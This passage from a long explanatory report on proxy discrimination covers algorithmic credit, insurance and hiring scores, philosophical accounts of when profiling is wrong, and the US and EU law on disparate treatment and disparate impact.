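Averaging can also fail to remove the group's influence. If the Scenario I lender keeps language in the file, the model can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the group, because nobody in the data from group +1 speaks the other group's language. Averaging over the group may then leave the effect of language in place. If the lender has only a ready-made score equal to A + X2, neither adding A to the model nor averaging it out changes anything, because the score already includes the group's influence.

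### Features that predict only through the group

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call a feature a proxy only if all of its predictive power comes from its correlation with the protected attribute. In their example, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, and its algorithm instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members are more likely to be genetically at risk, so it would add nothing to the forecast if the insurer knew who was at risk.

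Averaging removes a feature of this kind completely. If X had no effect of its own in the insurance example, the blind forecasts would be 0.18 and 0.12, but the averaged forecast would be 0.15 for everyone. If instead X had its effect of 0.05 and A had none, both methods would give forecasts of 0.15 and 0.10. X would keep its full weight, even though it would be just as useful for guessing someone's group.

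This distinction depends on what else the insurer has recorded. Suppose A predicts claims only because people in one group drive farther, and the insurer has no data on distance. Averaging then removes the effect of distance, although most people would consider distance a fair basis for pricing. The insurer could correct this by recording how far each customer drives.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring companies to use models that isolate the predictive power of features other than the protected attribute, as averaging does. They also suggest requiring companies to collect and disclose data on protected attributes, because nobody could check the result without that data.

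### Measuring a proxy

The table applies several measures to X in three versions of the insurance example. X and A are related in the same way in all three.

| Measure | X and A both affect risk | Only A affects risk | Only X affects risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between X and A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AUC for predicting A from X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| How many times more common X = 1 is when A = 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
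| Fall in the effect of X when the model includes A | 55% | 100% | 0% |

Only the last measure depends on the target. The others show how well X could reveal the group, whether or not this helps predict claims.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues for a measure that ignores the target, so that a feature's status as a proxy doesn't change from one prediction task to the next. Sharma also objects to averages such as correlation, because a feature can reveal group membership at a few values and be uninformative at the rest. In one simulation, the group made up 20% of people overall but 91% of those in the feature's most revealing tenth. The feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, and its AUC was 0.52.

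His test looks for the value, or range of values, at which the group's share is largest. It flags the feature if that share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. Fixing B requires equally strong evidence for every group, whereas a fixed threshold of 95% would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half of the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

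The company chooses B. Sharma uses 19 in some experiments and 3 in another. With B = 19, the insurer in our example would need a group share of 95% to flag X, so X passes at 80%. With B = 3, the threshold is 75%, and X fails. Sharma suggests choosing B by reference to the ratios of features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. That would make the test consistent with current practice, but could not show whether current practice is fair.

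Sharma also offers an alternative to deleting a flagged feature. Length of credit history, for example, can reveal that an applicant is old. A lender could cap very long histories, which would hide the most revealing values but keep some of the information about credit. Sharma's method automates such changes by calculating a correction for each person from the other features. He tested it on Californian census data in which lacking a high-school diploma partly revealed that a person belonged to the residual racial category "some other race". Deleting education reduced the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. In most settings of one version of the method, adjusting education instead preserved between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion lost.

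The test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss redundant encoding, as Sharma acknowledges. Each of the 400 weak features in the earlier calculation would pass, because even the most revealing tenth of its values is only about 1.4 times more common in one group than in the other. Yet together the features identify the group 98% of the time. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in alternatives to deleting features.

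The measure in the last row of the table comes from Pope and Sydnor's framework. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, used it to audit car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. The quotes were all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, at addresses in 923 zip codes. For each company, Huang and Hooker estimated how strongly prices followed the state's measure of average losses in an area. They then added an indicator for zip codes where at least half of the residents were not white and checked how much the estimate changed.

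The usual formula treats the two estimates as independent. But they come from the same prices, so most of their errors cancel when we subtract one from the other. By ignoring this, the usual formula greatly overstates the uncertainty about the change. For one company, the estimate changed by 12.5%, which the usual formula attributed to chance. The corrected standard error was less than a tenth as large, and the change was then highly significant. Across the 34 companies, the usual formula found no significant changes, and the corrected one found 34. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 companies whose estimates changed by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves. (Two passages of the paper give the number as 17.)

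This does not prove that 16 insurers used the loss measure as a substitute for race. The audit had no data on individual customers or on most of the factors insurers use, and the loss figures were several years older than the quotes. Insurers might charge more in minority areas for some other reason correlated with past losses. A separate comparison, which controlled for average losses and for whether an address was in Chicago, is easier to interpret. All 34 companies charged $34 to $158 more a year in mostly minority zip codes.

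Someone with access to the model can check whether it uses a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) developed methods for finding and removing such uses in trained models. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) did the same for linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. Their method looks for a component of the model that is closely correlated with the protected attribute and influences the result. Because a component can combine several features, this method can find proxies that no single feature reveals. But it could also flag X in the third version of our example, where X predicts only in its own right.

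Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, define a proxy by logic instead of statistics. A feature is a proxy if, in some context, it reveals the protected attribute with certainty. In the German credit records they use, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so any applicant who is both must be a man. They describe a male applicant whom the model rates as a good risk because of his age, savings, last loan, marital status and reason for borrowing. The explanation doesn't mention sex, but only men in the data fit it. This strict definition makes it possible to prove that an individual decision depends on a proxy. However, this proof would fail if the records included even one unmarried woman borrowing to buy a car, and a feature that identified the group 99% of the time would never count as a proxy.

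### Group cues in language models

A language model can often infer a person's group from ordinary text, which has no column to delete. Dialect, for example, affects grammar, spelling and word choice throughout a document. Sharma cites two studies of its effect on models' judgments. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models assigned systematically worse outcomes to speakers of African American English because of their dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of bias increased when models compared texts in different dialects side by side. An employer who tests a model on one application at a time might therefore underestimate its bias when it ranks applicants against each other.

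Such experiments use hypothetical decisions, so they can't show how often dialect affects real ones.

Sharma suggests screening text before it reaches the model. One program would estimate how strongly the text reveals the writer's group, and another would rewrite revealing passages, for example in standard English. He acknowledges that researchers have not extensively tested whether this preserves the meaning. Rewriting could also remove relevant information, such as how well an applicant for a writing job writes.

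### Correlation, history or intention

Measuring how a feature relates to the group does not settle whether to call it a proxy. In the draft paper *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) divides existing definitions of a proxy into those based on statistics, history and intention.

Under the simplest statistical definition, a proxy is any feature that is strongly correlated with membership in the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with this definition using the example of a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges. Nearly all of these graduates are women, but most women did not attend those colleges. We therefore have to decide whether a proxy must identify most of the group's members, or whether it is enough that the people it identifies belong to the group.

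Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids this problem, but Hellman objects that it excludes a case many people would include. A lender's algorithm has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and it rejects a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Zip codes are also correlated with income and wealth, so they would still predict repayment if the lender took race into account. That means they aren't proxies under a definition that requires a feature to predict *only* through race. A supporter of the definition could treat being a proxy as a matter of degree and use averaging to remove just the part of the effect that comes from race, leaving the part that comes from wealth.

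Historical definitions count zip codes as a proxy for race because past housing discrimination helps explain why the two are correlated. Johnson (2025) does not even require a current correlation. But these definitions probably exclude the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease might seek each other's support even in a society that had never treated them unjustly.

Under the third kind of definition, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it to select people by group. Hellman finds this view in US constitutional law. Neither the zip codes nor the Facebook group would then be proxies, and machine learning would involve almost none, because developers rarely choose features for that purpose. But parents' education could be a proxy if a university favoured applicants whose parents did not attend college in order to admit more students from minority groups. Legal scholars disagree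 about whether intending to help a group should count the same as intending to exclude it.

Hellman thinks all three kinds of definition describe ways people use the word "proxy", and that we can't choose between them by studying the concept alone. Her comparison is with proxy voting, where a club member appoints someone to vote in their place. What matters there is whom the member authorised, not whether the two usually agree. In discrimination, she argues, calling a feature a proxy means that we should judge its use as we would judge the use of the protected attribute itself. Such use needs a strong justification but isn't always wrong. Which features deserve this treatment depends on what discrimination is and why we protect the attribute.

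In the insurance example, what the insurer should remove depends on why we protect race. If the reason is that people should not be charged for the average behaviour of their racial group, the insurer should remove the 0.06 that living in a city adds by standing in for race, and may keep the 0.05 that it adds on its own. But if the reason is that companies should not extend the effects of past injustice, the 0.05 may also be objectionable, since segregation may have influenced who lives in the city.

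## When a sound statistical inference is profiling

People who call a score like R* in Scenario I profiling may be claiming that it uses statistics about groups, that this amounts to profiling, or that using the score is wrong. A lender can accept one of these claims without accepting the next.

Nearly every predictor uses group statistics. A bank that lowers the scores of applicants who missed a payment last year judges each of them by how other people who missed payments behaved. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch calls profiling in this broad sense a universal feature of human cognition.

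Profiling in the narrow sense also involves a protected group. *Racial Profiling* (Risse and Zeckhauser, 2004) defines racial profiling as any police action that relies on race, ethnicity or national origin "and not merely on the behavior of an individual". Earlier definitions contrasted relying on race with relying on behaviour. Risse and Zeckhauser object that police who stopped 40% of Black drivers and 20% of white drivers for the same speeding would be relying on both race and behaviour, and would still be profiling. They also wanted a definition that left open whether profiling is wrong. If we extend their definition from police to banks, R* in Scenario I is profiling, because it relies on the applicant's group as well as their record.

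Whether profiling is wrong is harder to settle. Mogensen cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67% of Americans said police may never treat race as a predictor of crime when deciding which motorists to stop. He thinks philosophers have not yet fully explained what makes such stops wrong.

### Accurate generalizations and their price

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that all judgment involves generalizing. Even a loan officer who interviews every applicant relies on what people who gave similar answers went on to do. If Schauer is right, a rejected applicant who says "judge me, not my group" can only be asking for different generalizations.

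Schauer also thought that some accurate generalizations are worth giving up, partly because people tend to give race and sex more weight than the statistics justify. Coe (2004), in *Profiling, Good and Bad*, quotes him as saying that equal treatment "ignores real differences" and therefore has a drawback. In Scenario I, ignoring the groups nearly doubles the lender's mistakes, but the increase is much smaller when the groups' base rates are closer together.

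The worry about overusing group membership applies less to R* than to a loan officer, because R* gives membership exactly the weight the data support. But an official who sees the score and doesn't realise that it already accounts for group membership could mark the applicant down for it a second time.

We also need a way to decide which accurate generalizations to give up, and Hinsch argues that the usual lists of protected attributes don't provide one. They record which groups have suffered discrimination, but most people don't think it unjust that young drivers pay higher premiums for their age, and premiums that ignore sex make women pay for men's accidents. He thinks discrimination is a social practice that places unreasonable burdens on people. A single employer who rejects women acts badly, but the women can find work elsewhere unless nearly every employer does the same.

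Accuracy therefore has a drawback as well as benefits. Lenders who have the same data and all use the most accurate score will refuse the same people, so a good borrower in group −1 whom one of them refuses cannot get a loan from the others. If the lenders instead had different prejudices, one might accept a borrower whom another refused.

### Treating someone as an individual

Many philosophers say profiling is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen illustrate the idea with a college official who glances at an application and throws it away because the applicant's name suggests he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. The official seems to wrong the applicant, but it is less obvious what treating him as an individual would have involved.

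Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Munch and Knudsen quote, answers that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not. R* passes this test, but the college official fails it because he ignored the rest of the application. In Scenario I, a lender who looks only at the financial record also fails, because group membership is relevant too, so the demand for individual treatment becomes an argument for using group membership.

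Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about a particular way of wronging someone into a general duty to be careful with evidence. A weather forecaster who ignores half the available measurements breaks that duty but wrongs no one in this way.

Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, proposes instead that people matter as individuals because they can shape their own lives. Respecting them as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to available evidence of how they have done so through their choices. He compares ignoring those choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. Our predictions must also leave room for people to choose differently in future. The complaint applies beyond race, since an employer who rejects someone for an old conviction, despite clear evidence of rehabilitation, fails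 to respect them in the same way.

Eidelson's condition requires us to include information but never to exclude true and relevant facts, so he sees nothing inherently disrespectful in drawing an inference from race. The inference becomes disrespectful when we let it replace evidence of what the person has done.

In Scenario I, the lender that looks only at the group fails Eidelson's condition, however accurate it is, because nothing an applicant has done affects its decision. R* meets the condition because it gives the applicant's record its full weight as evidence. This may not satisfy an applicant from group −1 whose record is average for a repayer and who still has only a 50% chance of repaying. The lender has considered their conduct, but Eidelson's condition does not guarantee that good conduct will be enough to get a loan.

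His account can even require using race. If racial bias affects the grades or references that a college relies on, the same record can be evidence of different abilities in applicants of different races. A college that ignores race will then misjudge some applicants as individuals.

Munch and Knudsen think Eidelson has picked out the wrong feature of a person, because locking someone up unjustly disregards their autonomy but need not disregard their individuality. They suggest that treating people as individuals means paying attention to them as agents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. They also distinguish groups that can act, such as a company that defaults on a loan, from social categories such as race, which can't. A low repayment rate in a racial group only summarizes what many separate people did. A lender may learn something from that rate, but an applicant isn't responsible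 for the defaults behind it.

### Does a fair predictor have to be a cause?

Hinsch describes another worry, that profiling judges people by features that don't affect the outcome. As far as we know, being a woman has no direct effect on how productive someone is, so it seems unfair for an employer to estimate productivity from sex, even if the two are correlated.

Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose platinum blondes in some society have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, although nothing about being blonde causes it. Williams argues that doctors there would not be justified in profiling blondes.

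The example may persuade us because it involves an embarrassing disease and unwelcome suspicion, rather than because there is no causal link. If the doctors offered blondes an optional free test, the lack of a causal link would seem much less important. The breast cancer model described earlier uses race to predict risk, although no one has fully explained the association, and it identifies more of the Black women who need extra screening.

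Requiring predictors to be causes would also exclude some of the evidence that seems fairest. In Scenario I, the financial record is a sign of reliability but does not cause anyone to repay. It is the diagnostic kind of evidence that Di Bello and colleagues preferred.

The rule can also permit too much. Suppose members of group −1 default more often because prejudiced employers don't hire them. Group membership then affects repayment, and a lender could cite the employers' prejudice to show that its score uses a real cause. A causal link makes a correlation more likely to last, but it does not show that acting on the correlation is fair.

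### Demeaning people and compounding injustice

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argued that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people by treating them as having lower moral worth than others. Whether a distinction demeans depends on its meaning in a particular society, not on the decision maker's intentions or the accuracy of the statistics. Charging young drivers higher premiums doesn't demean them, because young people as a class have no history of being treated as inferior. A bank may well demean members of a group that banks once shut out if it demands better records from them than from others.

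Hellman later argued that we also have a reason not to compound earlier injustice, which we do when we use its effects as grounds for a further disadvantage. One of her examples is an insurer that charges women more because their partners have beaten them. The women may really be more likely to make a claim, but the insurer makes them pay for a wrong done to them. Hellman thinks other reasons can outweigh this one, so the insurer could still be justified in charging the women more.

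The two tests can give different results. A bank that judges everyone by wealth does not obviously demean anyone, but it may compound injustice if discrimination in housing or employment has left one group poorer.

They also differ when nobody can see what a model is doing. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies a version of Eidelson's theory to algorithms and explains much of their wrongness by the harm they do, the demeaning message they send and the stigma they reinforce. He admits that, on this theory, an algorithm that discriminates in secret may in some circumstances be morally neutral. He defends the theory by treating openness as a precondition for trust, accountability and other things we value. The duty not to compound injustice doesn't have this problem, because an applicant loses the loan whether or not anyone knows why.

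Almost any useful predictor can compound injustice in an unjust society, which is a difficulty for this account. A lender can't always avoid this by ignoring the effects of injustice. If an applicant can't repay because an employer treated them unfairly, lending to them anyway may leave them with a default as well.

### The case for profiling from its consequences

Risse and Zeckhauser argue that police use of race can sometimes be justified. They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that the police can prevent more crime for the same money and disruption by taking this into account. If either assumption is false, they say, the practice cannot be defended. They also condemn abusive policing, and searches of minorities beyond what helps an investigation.

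Risse and Zeckhauser measure the benefit of profiling by comparing a group's share of offenders with its share of the population. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the offender belongs to a group that makes up 25% of the population, a member of that group is 2.4 times as likely to be guilty as a random person. Police should still search every group, but at different rates, because searching only that group would give everyone else what Risse and Zeckhauser call a "free crime".

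Randall Kennedy, a law professor, had rejected the police case for profiling in "Suspect Policy" (*The New Republic*, 1999). According to Risse and Zeckhauser, he argued that supporters of profiling leave out the resentment, hurt and loss of trust it causes among minorities. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that a utilitarian should count only the harm that profiling adds. They think that racial profiling would offend nobody in a society without racism, and that Black Americans would be only slightly better off if the United States kept its racism but had no profiling. They call most of the harm of profiling "expressive", meaning that it comes mainly from other injustices that profiling brings to mind.

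Risse and Zeckhauser suggest that the harms of different racist practices may overlap, so that ending just one makes little difference. But if a society counts harms this way and assesses ten such practices one at a time, it might keep them all, even though ending all ten would help greatly. Risse and Zeckhauser answer that profiling, unlike most such practices, has a useful purpose, but this doesn't resolve the problem if several of the ten are useful too.

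Risse and Zeckhauser also consider whether profiling is unfair to innocent people the police stop. They think an unequal burden can be fair if the group that bears it gains more than it loses. Black Americans might gain overall, because most crime by Black offenders has Black victims. Another possibility is to compensate everyone the police search but do not arrest. Risse and Zeckhauser admit that much of this depends on facts that are hard to establish. They doubt, for example, that the argument justifies drug searches on the New Jersey Turnpike.

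Lever (2007) replies that profiling adds to racism as well as reflecting it, because it encourages people to see Black Americans as criminals instead of as likely victims of crime, and may keep them from living or working in white neighbourhoods. Lever cites an estimate that the police arrest only 2% of Black people for any crime in a given year, so even an accurate comparison between groups casts suspicion on many innocent people. Lever also questions the claim that white people wouldn't mind being profiled, since they would probably object to being classed as members of a group prone to crime, even if they didn't object to being classed as white.

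Lever still allows that profiling might be justified as an exceptional measure, with special regulation and compensation. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much harm profiling adds, which neither side has measured.

### Amnesty's call for a ban

Others object to predicting wrongdoing at all, even without protected attributes. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines risk profiling as an assessment of how likely individuals or groups are to break a law or rule, which includes a score that uses only wealth. Amnesty objects that such systems single people out mainly by group probabilities rather than by individual behaviour that concretely indicates fraud or crime. It calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, and for safeguards in other areas, such as transparency and effective remedies.

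Amnesty does not think better data or fairness corrections can fix these systems. It argues that data about people always reflect the society that produced them, and that officials often measure the wrong thing, such as rearrest instead of reoffending. It concludes that a government that uses such data to predict crime or fraud will target marginalised people and compound past injustice.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) gives a reason to take the broader objection seriously. He asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Even with equal error rates, someone could object that a court shouldn't detain people for crimes they haven't committed, or that defendants can't understand or challenge their scores.

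Under a ban, officials would still have to decide whom to investigate. They could wait for specific evidence about a person, as Amnesty's distinction suggests, or choose people at random. Random checks spread the burden evenly, but if only 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent, as critics of Amsterdam's system said, 97 of every 100 people checked will have committed no fraud. Officials could also rely on caseworkers' judgment, but Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased. Amnesty's case is strongest where the model isn't clearly better at finding the cases that deserve investigation, as in Amsterdam's pilot.

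### Four scores compared

We can apply these accounts to four scores. The first is R* in Scenario I, which uses the applicant's group and financial record. The second replaces the group with the language spoken at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the group. The third is R* in Scenario II, which uses only wealth. The fourth is the corrected score in Scenario II, which adjusts wealth by group to satisfy equalized odds.

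The principles in the table come from the writers, but the writers did not discuss these four scores, so the verdicts are this report's application of their views.

| Account | Group and record | Language and record | Wealth | Wealth corrected by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schauer: forgo some accurate generalizations | May be worth forgoing | May be worth forgoing | Acceptable | Does not generalize about the applicant |
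| Lippert-Rasmussen: use all relevant information | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Eidelson: give weight to people's choices | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Causal relevance | Objectionable without a direct effect | Objectionable | Acceptable | Does not apply |
| Hellman: do not demean | Objectionable if the group has low status | Same, if people can tell | Acceptable | Probably acceptable |
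| Hellman: do not compound injustice | Objectionable if injustice lowered repayment | Same | Objectionable if injustice caused the wealth gap | Fewer unjust refusals, but more defaults |
| Risse and Zeckhauser: weigh consequences and burdens | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts | Acceptable if useful | Depends on the facts |
| Amnesty, if the score selected people for a fraud investigation | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

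The first two scores get almost the same verdicts. They give every applicant the same number, so it would be strange if a lender could correct a wrong by removing group membership from the inputs and keeping language. The only clear difference is that the public may find it harder to see what the second lender is doing.

All four scores are acceptable under both accounts of individual treatment. The accounts explain what is wrong with the college official who threw away the application, but not why anyone should object to a score that uses race alongside everything else. People who object to that score but accept one that uses wealth need another reason, such as the harm of demeaning people.

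Harm alone may not separate those two scores either. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen calls differential treatment direct when it uses group membership as a variable and indirect when it uses variables correlated with membership. By this definition, using the first score is direct differential treatment and using the wealth score is indirect. Thomsen argues that indirect discrimination is bad because of the harm it causes. But Scenarios I and II have identical scores and outcomes in each group, so a bank would refuse the same number of good borrowers with either score. If the first score is worse because of its effects, the extra harm must come from something the data leave out, such as how people feel when they learn that a bank has used their group against them.

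### Does accuracy excuse using the group?

Accuracy is a defence against some complaints. Including sex in a reoffending score, for example, can correct an overestimate of women's risk. A lender whose beliefs about a group are false can't use this defence.

In Scenario I, though, a lender using the most accurate score still refuses half of the good borrowers in group −1. These borrowers can accept that the lender's probabilities are right and still object that their group bears too much of the burden of uncertainty. To answer them, the lender has to show that this burden is fair.

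One possible test, from Risse and Zeckhauser, is whether the burdened group gains overall. Compared with a score that uses only the financial record, using R* prevents about three defaults in group −1 for every loan denied that would have been repaid. If a default harms a borrower more than about a third as much as a repaid loan helps one, the group is better off under R*. But the members who are denied loans they would have repaid don't benefit when others avoid default.

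Lending also differs from the policing that Risse and Zeckhauser discussed. They defended profiling as a way to provide security, which benefits everyone, when police must decide quickly. In most other areas, they expected a strong case for using much more information about each person, and a lender has time to collect it. In Scenario I, a second independent record would improve accuracy slightly more than knowing the group does. Where a lender can afford such a record, accuracy is a weak reason to use the group instead.

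When the police search an innocent driver, the driver can usually show within minutes that they have no drugs. But a good borrower who doesn't get a loan never has the chance to show they would have repaid it, so the lender doesn't know whom it wrongly refused and can't compensate them.

The case for the first score is stronger when a high score leads to help. For example, doctors can explain the risks of extra breast cancer screening to a woman, and she can decline it. The case is weaker when the score leads to detention or refusal, when the group already has low status, or when the decision maker could get better evidence and hasn't tried.

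### Is the corrected score profiling too?

If profiling means any decision that relies on someone's protected group, using the corrected score in Scenario II is profiling, since two equally wealthy applicants can get different decisions because of their groups.

Setting a different loan threshold for each group isn't profiling in the narrow sense of judging a person by statistics about their group. The lender believes that both applicants are equally likely to repay, and group membership plays no part in that belief. It uses the group only to decide how likely repayment must be for it to approve a loan. The lender needs group statistics to choose how much to adjust that threshold, but it can use them without profiling anyone in this sense.

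This doesn't show that the correction is fair. It is still direct differential treatment on Thomsen's definition, and the refused applicant can reasonably ask for a justification. The lender's purpose, to share the burden of uncertainty more evenly, is part of that justification but can't be all of it. If a good purpose were enough, it would also excuse police who profile because they sincerely want to prevent crime.

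A better argument, based on Hellman's principles, is that the two practices treat people differently in ways that matter morally. The first score marks down members of a group because others in it have defaulted. If the group already has low status, this can reinforce the idea that its members are unreliable. Being refused under the correction does not imply that an applicant is unreliable. If injustice caused the wealth gap, the correction also reduces one of the effects of that injustice.

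The refused applicant might answer that a lender should not treat them worse to help a group. Eidelson discusses a rule of this kind, which the legal scholar Patrick Shin calls the "Principle of Individual Priority". Eidelson points out that the rule forbids sacrificing people's rights for a social goal but assumes, without explaining why, that treating people differently by race violates a right. The applicant can still say that the lender has given them no good reason for treating them worse.

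Eidelson's argument for using race to correct biased records gives the lender little support. That argument concerns cases where the same record means different things in different groups, so using race makes the judgment about each person more accurate. In Scenario II, the same wealth means the same chance of repaying in both groups, so the lender isn't correcting a mistake about either applicant.

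The people the correction helps and burdens are also a poor fit for its purpose. In group −1, it raises the share of people who get loans from 8% to 24%, but the new borrowers are all richer than most of their group. Most of them default, so not all of them benefit. Most people in group −1 are still too poor to get a loan, though they may have suffered most from any injustice behind the wealth gap. In group +1, the people who lose loans are the poorest of those who would have had one.

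Narayanan recalls that he and his co-authors argued in their textbook that unequal error rates are at best a sign that something may be wrong, and that nobody should treat equal rates as a constraint to satisfy. He adds that no scientific test can determine how strong a correction a lender should apply, because this depends on values that people have to argue about politically. He cites Solon Barocas's warning that many fairness corrections might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people recognised this. Hardt, Price and Srebro made the comparison with affirmative action openly.

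A lender that wants to defend the correction openly has to say why the groups differ. In Scenario I, it can explain that equalizing error rates stops it from using anyone's group against them. In Scenario II, it has to argue that the wealth gap is unjust, that its borrowers should help bear the cost of addressing it, and that changing who gets loans is a good way to address it. Risse and Zeckhauser raise a similar question about searching everyone at an equal rate to avoid profiling, which costs more. They think the extra money would do more good if a society spent it on reducing the underlying racism. The lender's critics could likewise argue that the money the correction costs should be spent on the wealth gap itself, although a single lender can do much less about that gap than a government can.

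## What the law allows

Under European Union law, nearly every credit score counts as profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. A score based only on wealth meets this definition, as does one based on race. The GDPR regulates profiling but does not ban it, and the United States has no equivalent federal law. In both places, whether a lender may use group membership depends mainly on discrimination law.

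*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses "discrimination" for objectionable or illegal distinctions and "differentiation" for neutral ones. Most discrimination laws apply only to a list of protected characteristics. If a bank refused people because of an odd pattern in their phone use, these laws would not apply unless the pattern was correlated with one of those characteristics.

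American and European laws both restrict treating people differently because of their group. They also restrict neutral practices that disadvantage a group. Accuracy rarely excuses different treatment, but it can help justify a neutral practice.

### Using group membership in the United States

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to do this on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can break this law without being prejudiced or wrong about the group. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay nearly 15% more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled the practice illegal,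 because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on similar grounds, and on marital status and age. The bank in this report's opening example therefore could not legally use ethnicity, no matter how much it improved the bank's forecasts. Accuracy can justify using age, however. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, lets a lender include age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system doesn't count being 62 or older against an applicant.

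Courts, police and other public bodies must also obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. If they classify people by race, they must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A classification by sex must be substantially related to an important aim. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. By the state's figures, police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, 11 times the rate of 0.18% for women that age. The Supreme Court still called the connection between being male and driving drunk "unduly tenuous".

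The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more receptive to statistics in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison after COMPAS rated him high risk, and he objected that the tool took his sex into account. The court answered that men reoffend more often than women, a pattern also found in the Florida data described earlier, so a tool that ignored sex would misestimate the risk for both. It concluded that including sex promoted accuracy and served no discriminatory purpose.

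The ruling is narrower than that conclusion suggests. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process but did not bring an equal protection claim, so the court never applied the test from *Craig v. Boren*. It also found no proof that sex had influenced his sentence. Judges in Wisconsin may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also receive written warnings, including that the score is based on group data and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it does not permit risk tools to use race.

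### Neutral scores with unequal results

Removing the protected attribute protects an employer from one kind of claim but not from a claim of disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII in 1991.

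The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to disparate-impact claims, describes how they proceed. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

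Accuracy helps the employer justify the practice but is not enough on its own, because two equally accurate models can select very different shares of a group. An employer that could switch between them without any disadvantage would have trouble defending the one with the larger disparity.

A claim usually starts with a disparity in selection rates. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The table applies this rule of thumb to decisions from earlier sections, as though each were a hiring decision.

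| Decisions | Selection rates | Lower rate as share of higher | Four-fifths rule | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented table, single threshold | 75% and 50% | 67% | Fails | Fails |
| Invented table, after correction | 66% and 58% | 88% | Passes | Passes |
| Invented table, perfect prediction | 75% and 60% | 80% | Just passes | Passes |
| Invented table, random choice in group b to match group a's rate | 75% and 75% | 100% | Passes | Fails |
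| Scenario I, corrected score | 76% and 24% | 32% | Fails | Passes |

The four-fifths rule is a loose form of demographic parity, so decisions can pass it and fail equalized odds, or the reverse. An employer that fails the rule hasn't necessarily broken the law, since the employer can still justify the practice. Under the Guidelines, a test may also be unfair when members of one group score lower but don't do correspondingly worse in the job. This standard is closer to calibration than to equalized odds, because it compares the job performance of people with the same score. A worker could offer unequal error rates as evidence, but no general federal discrimination statute makes equal error rates the legal test.

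### The federal retreat since 2025

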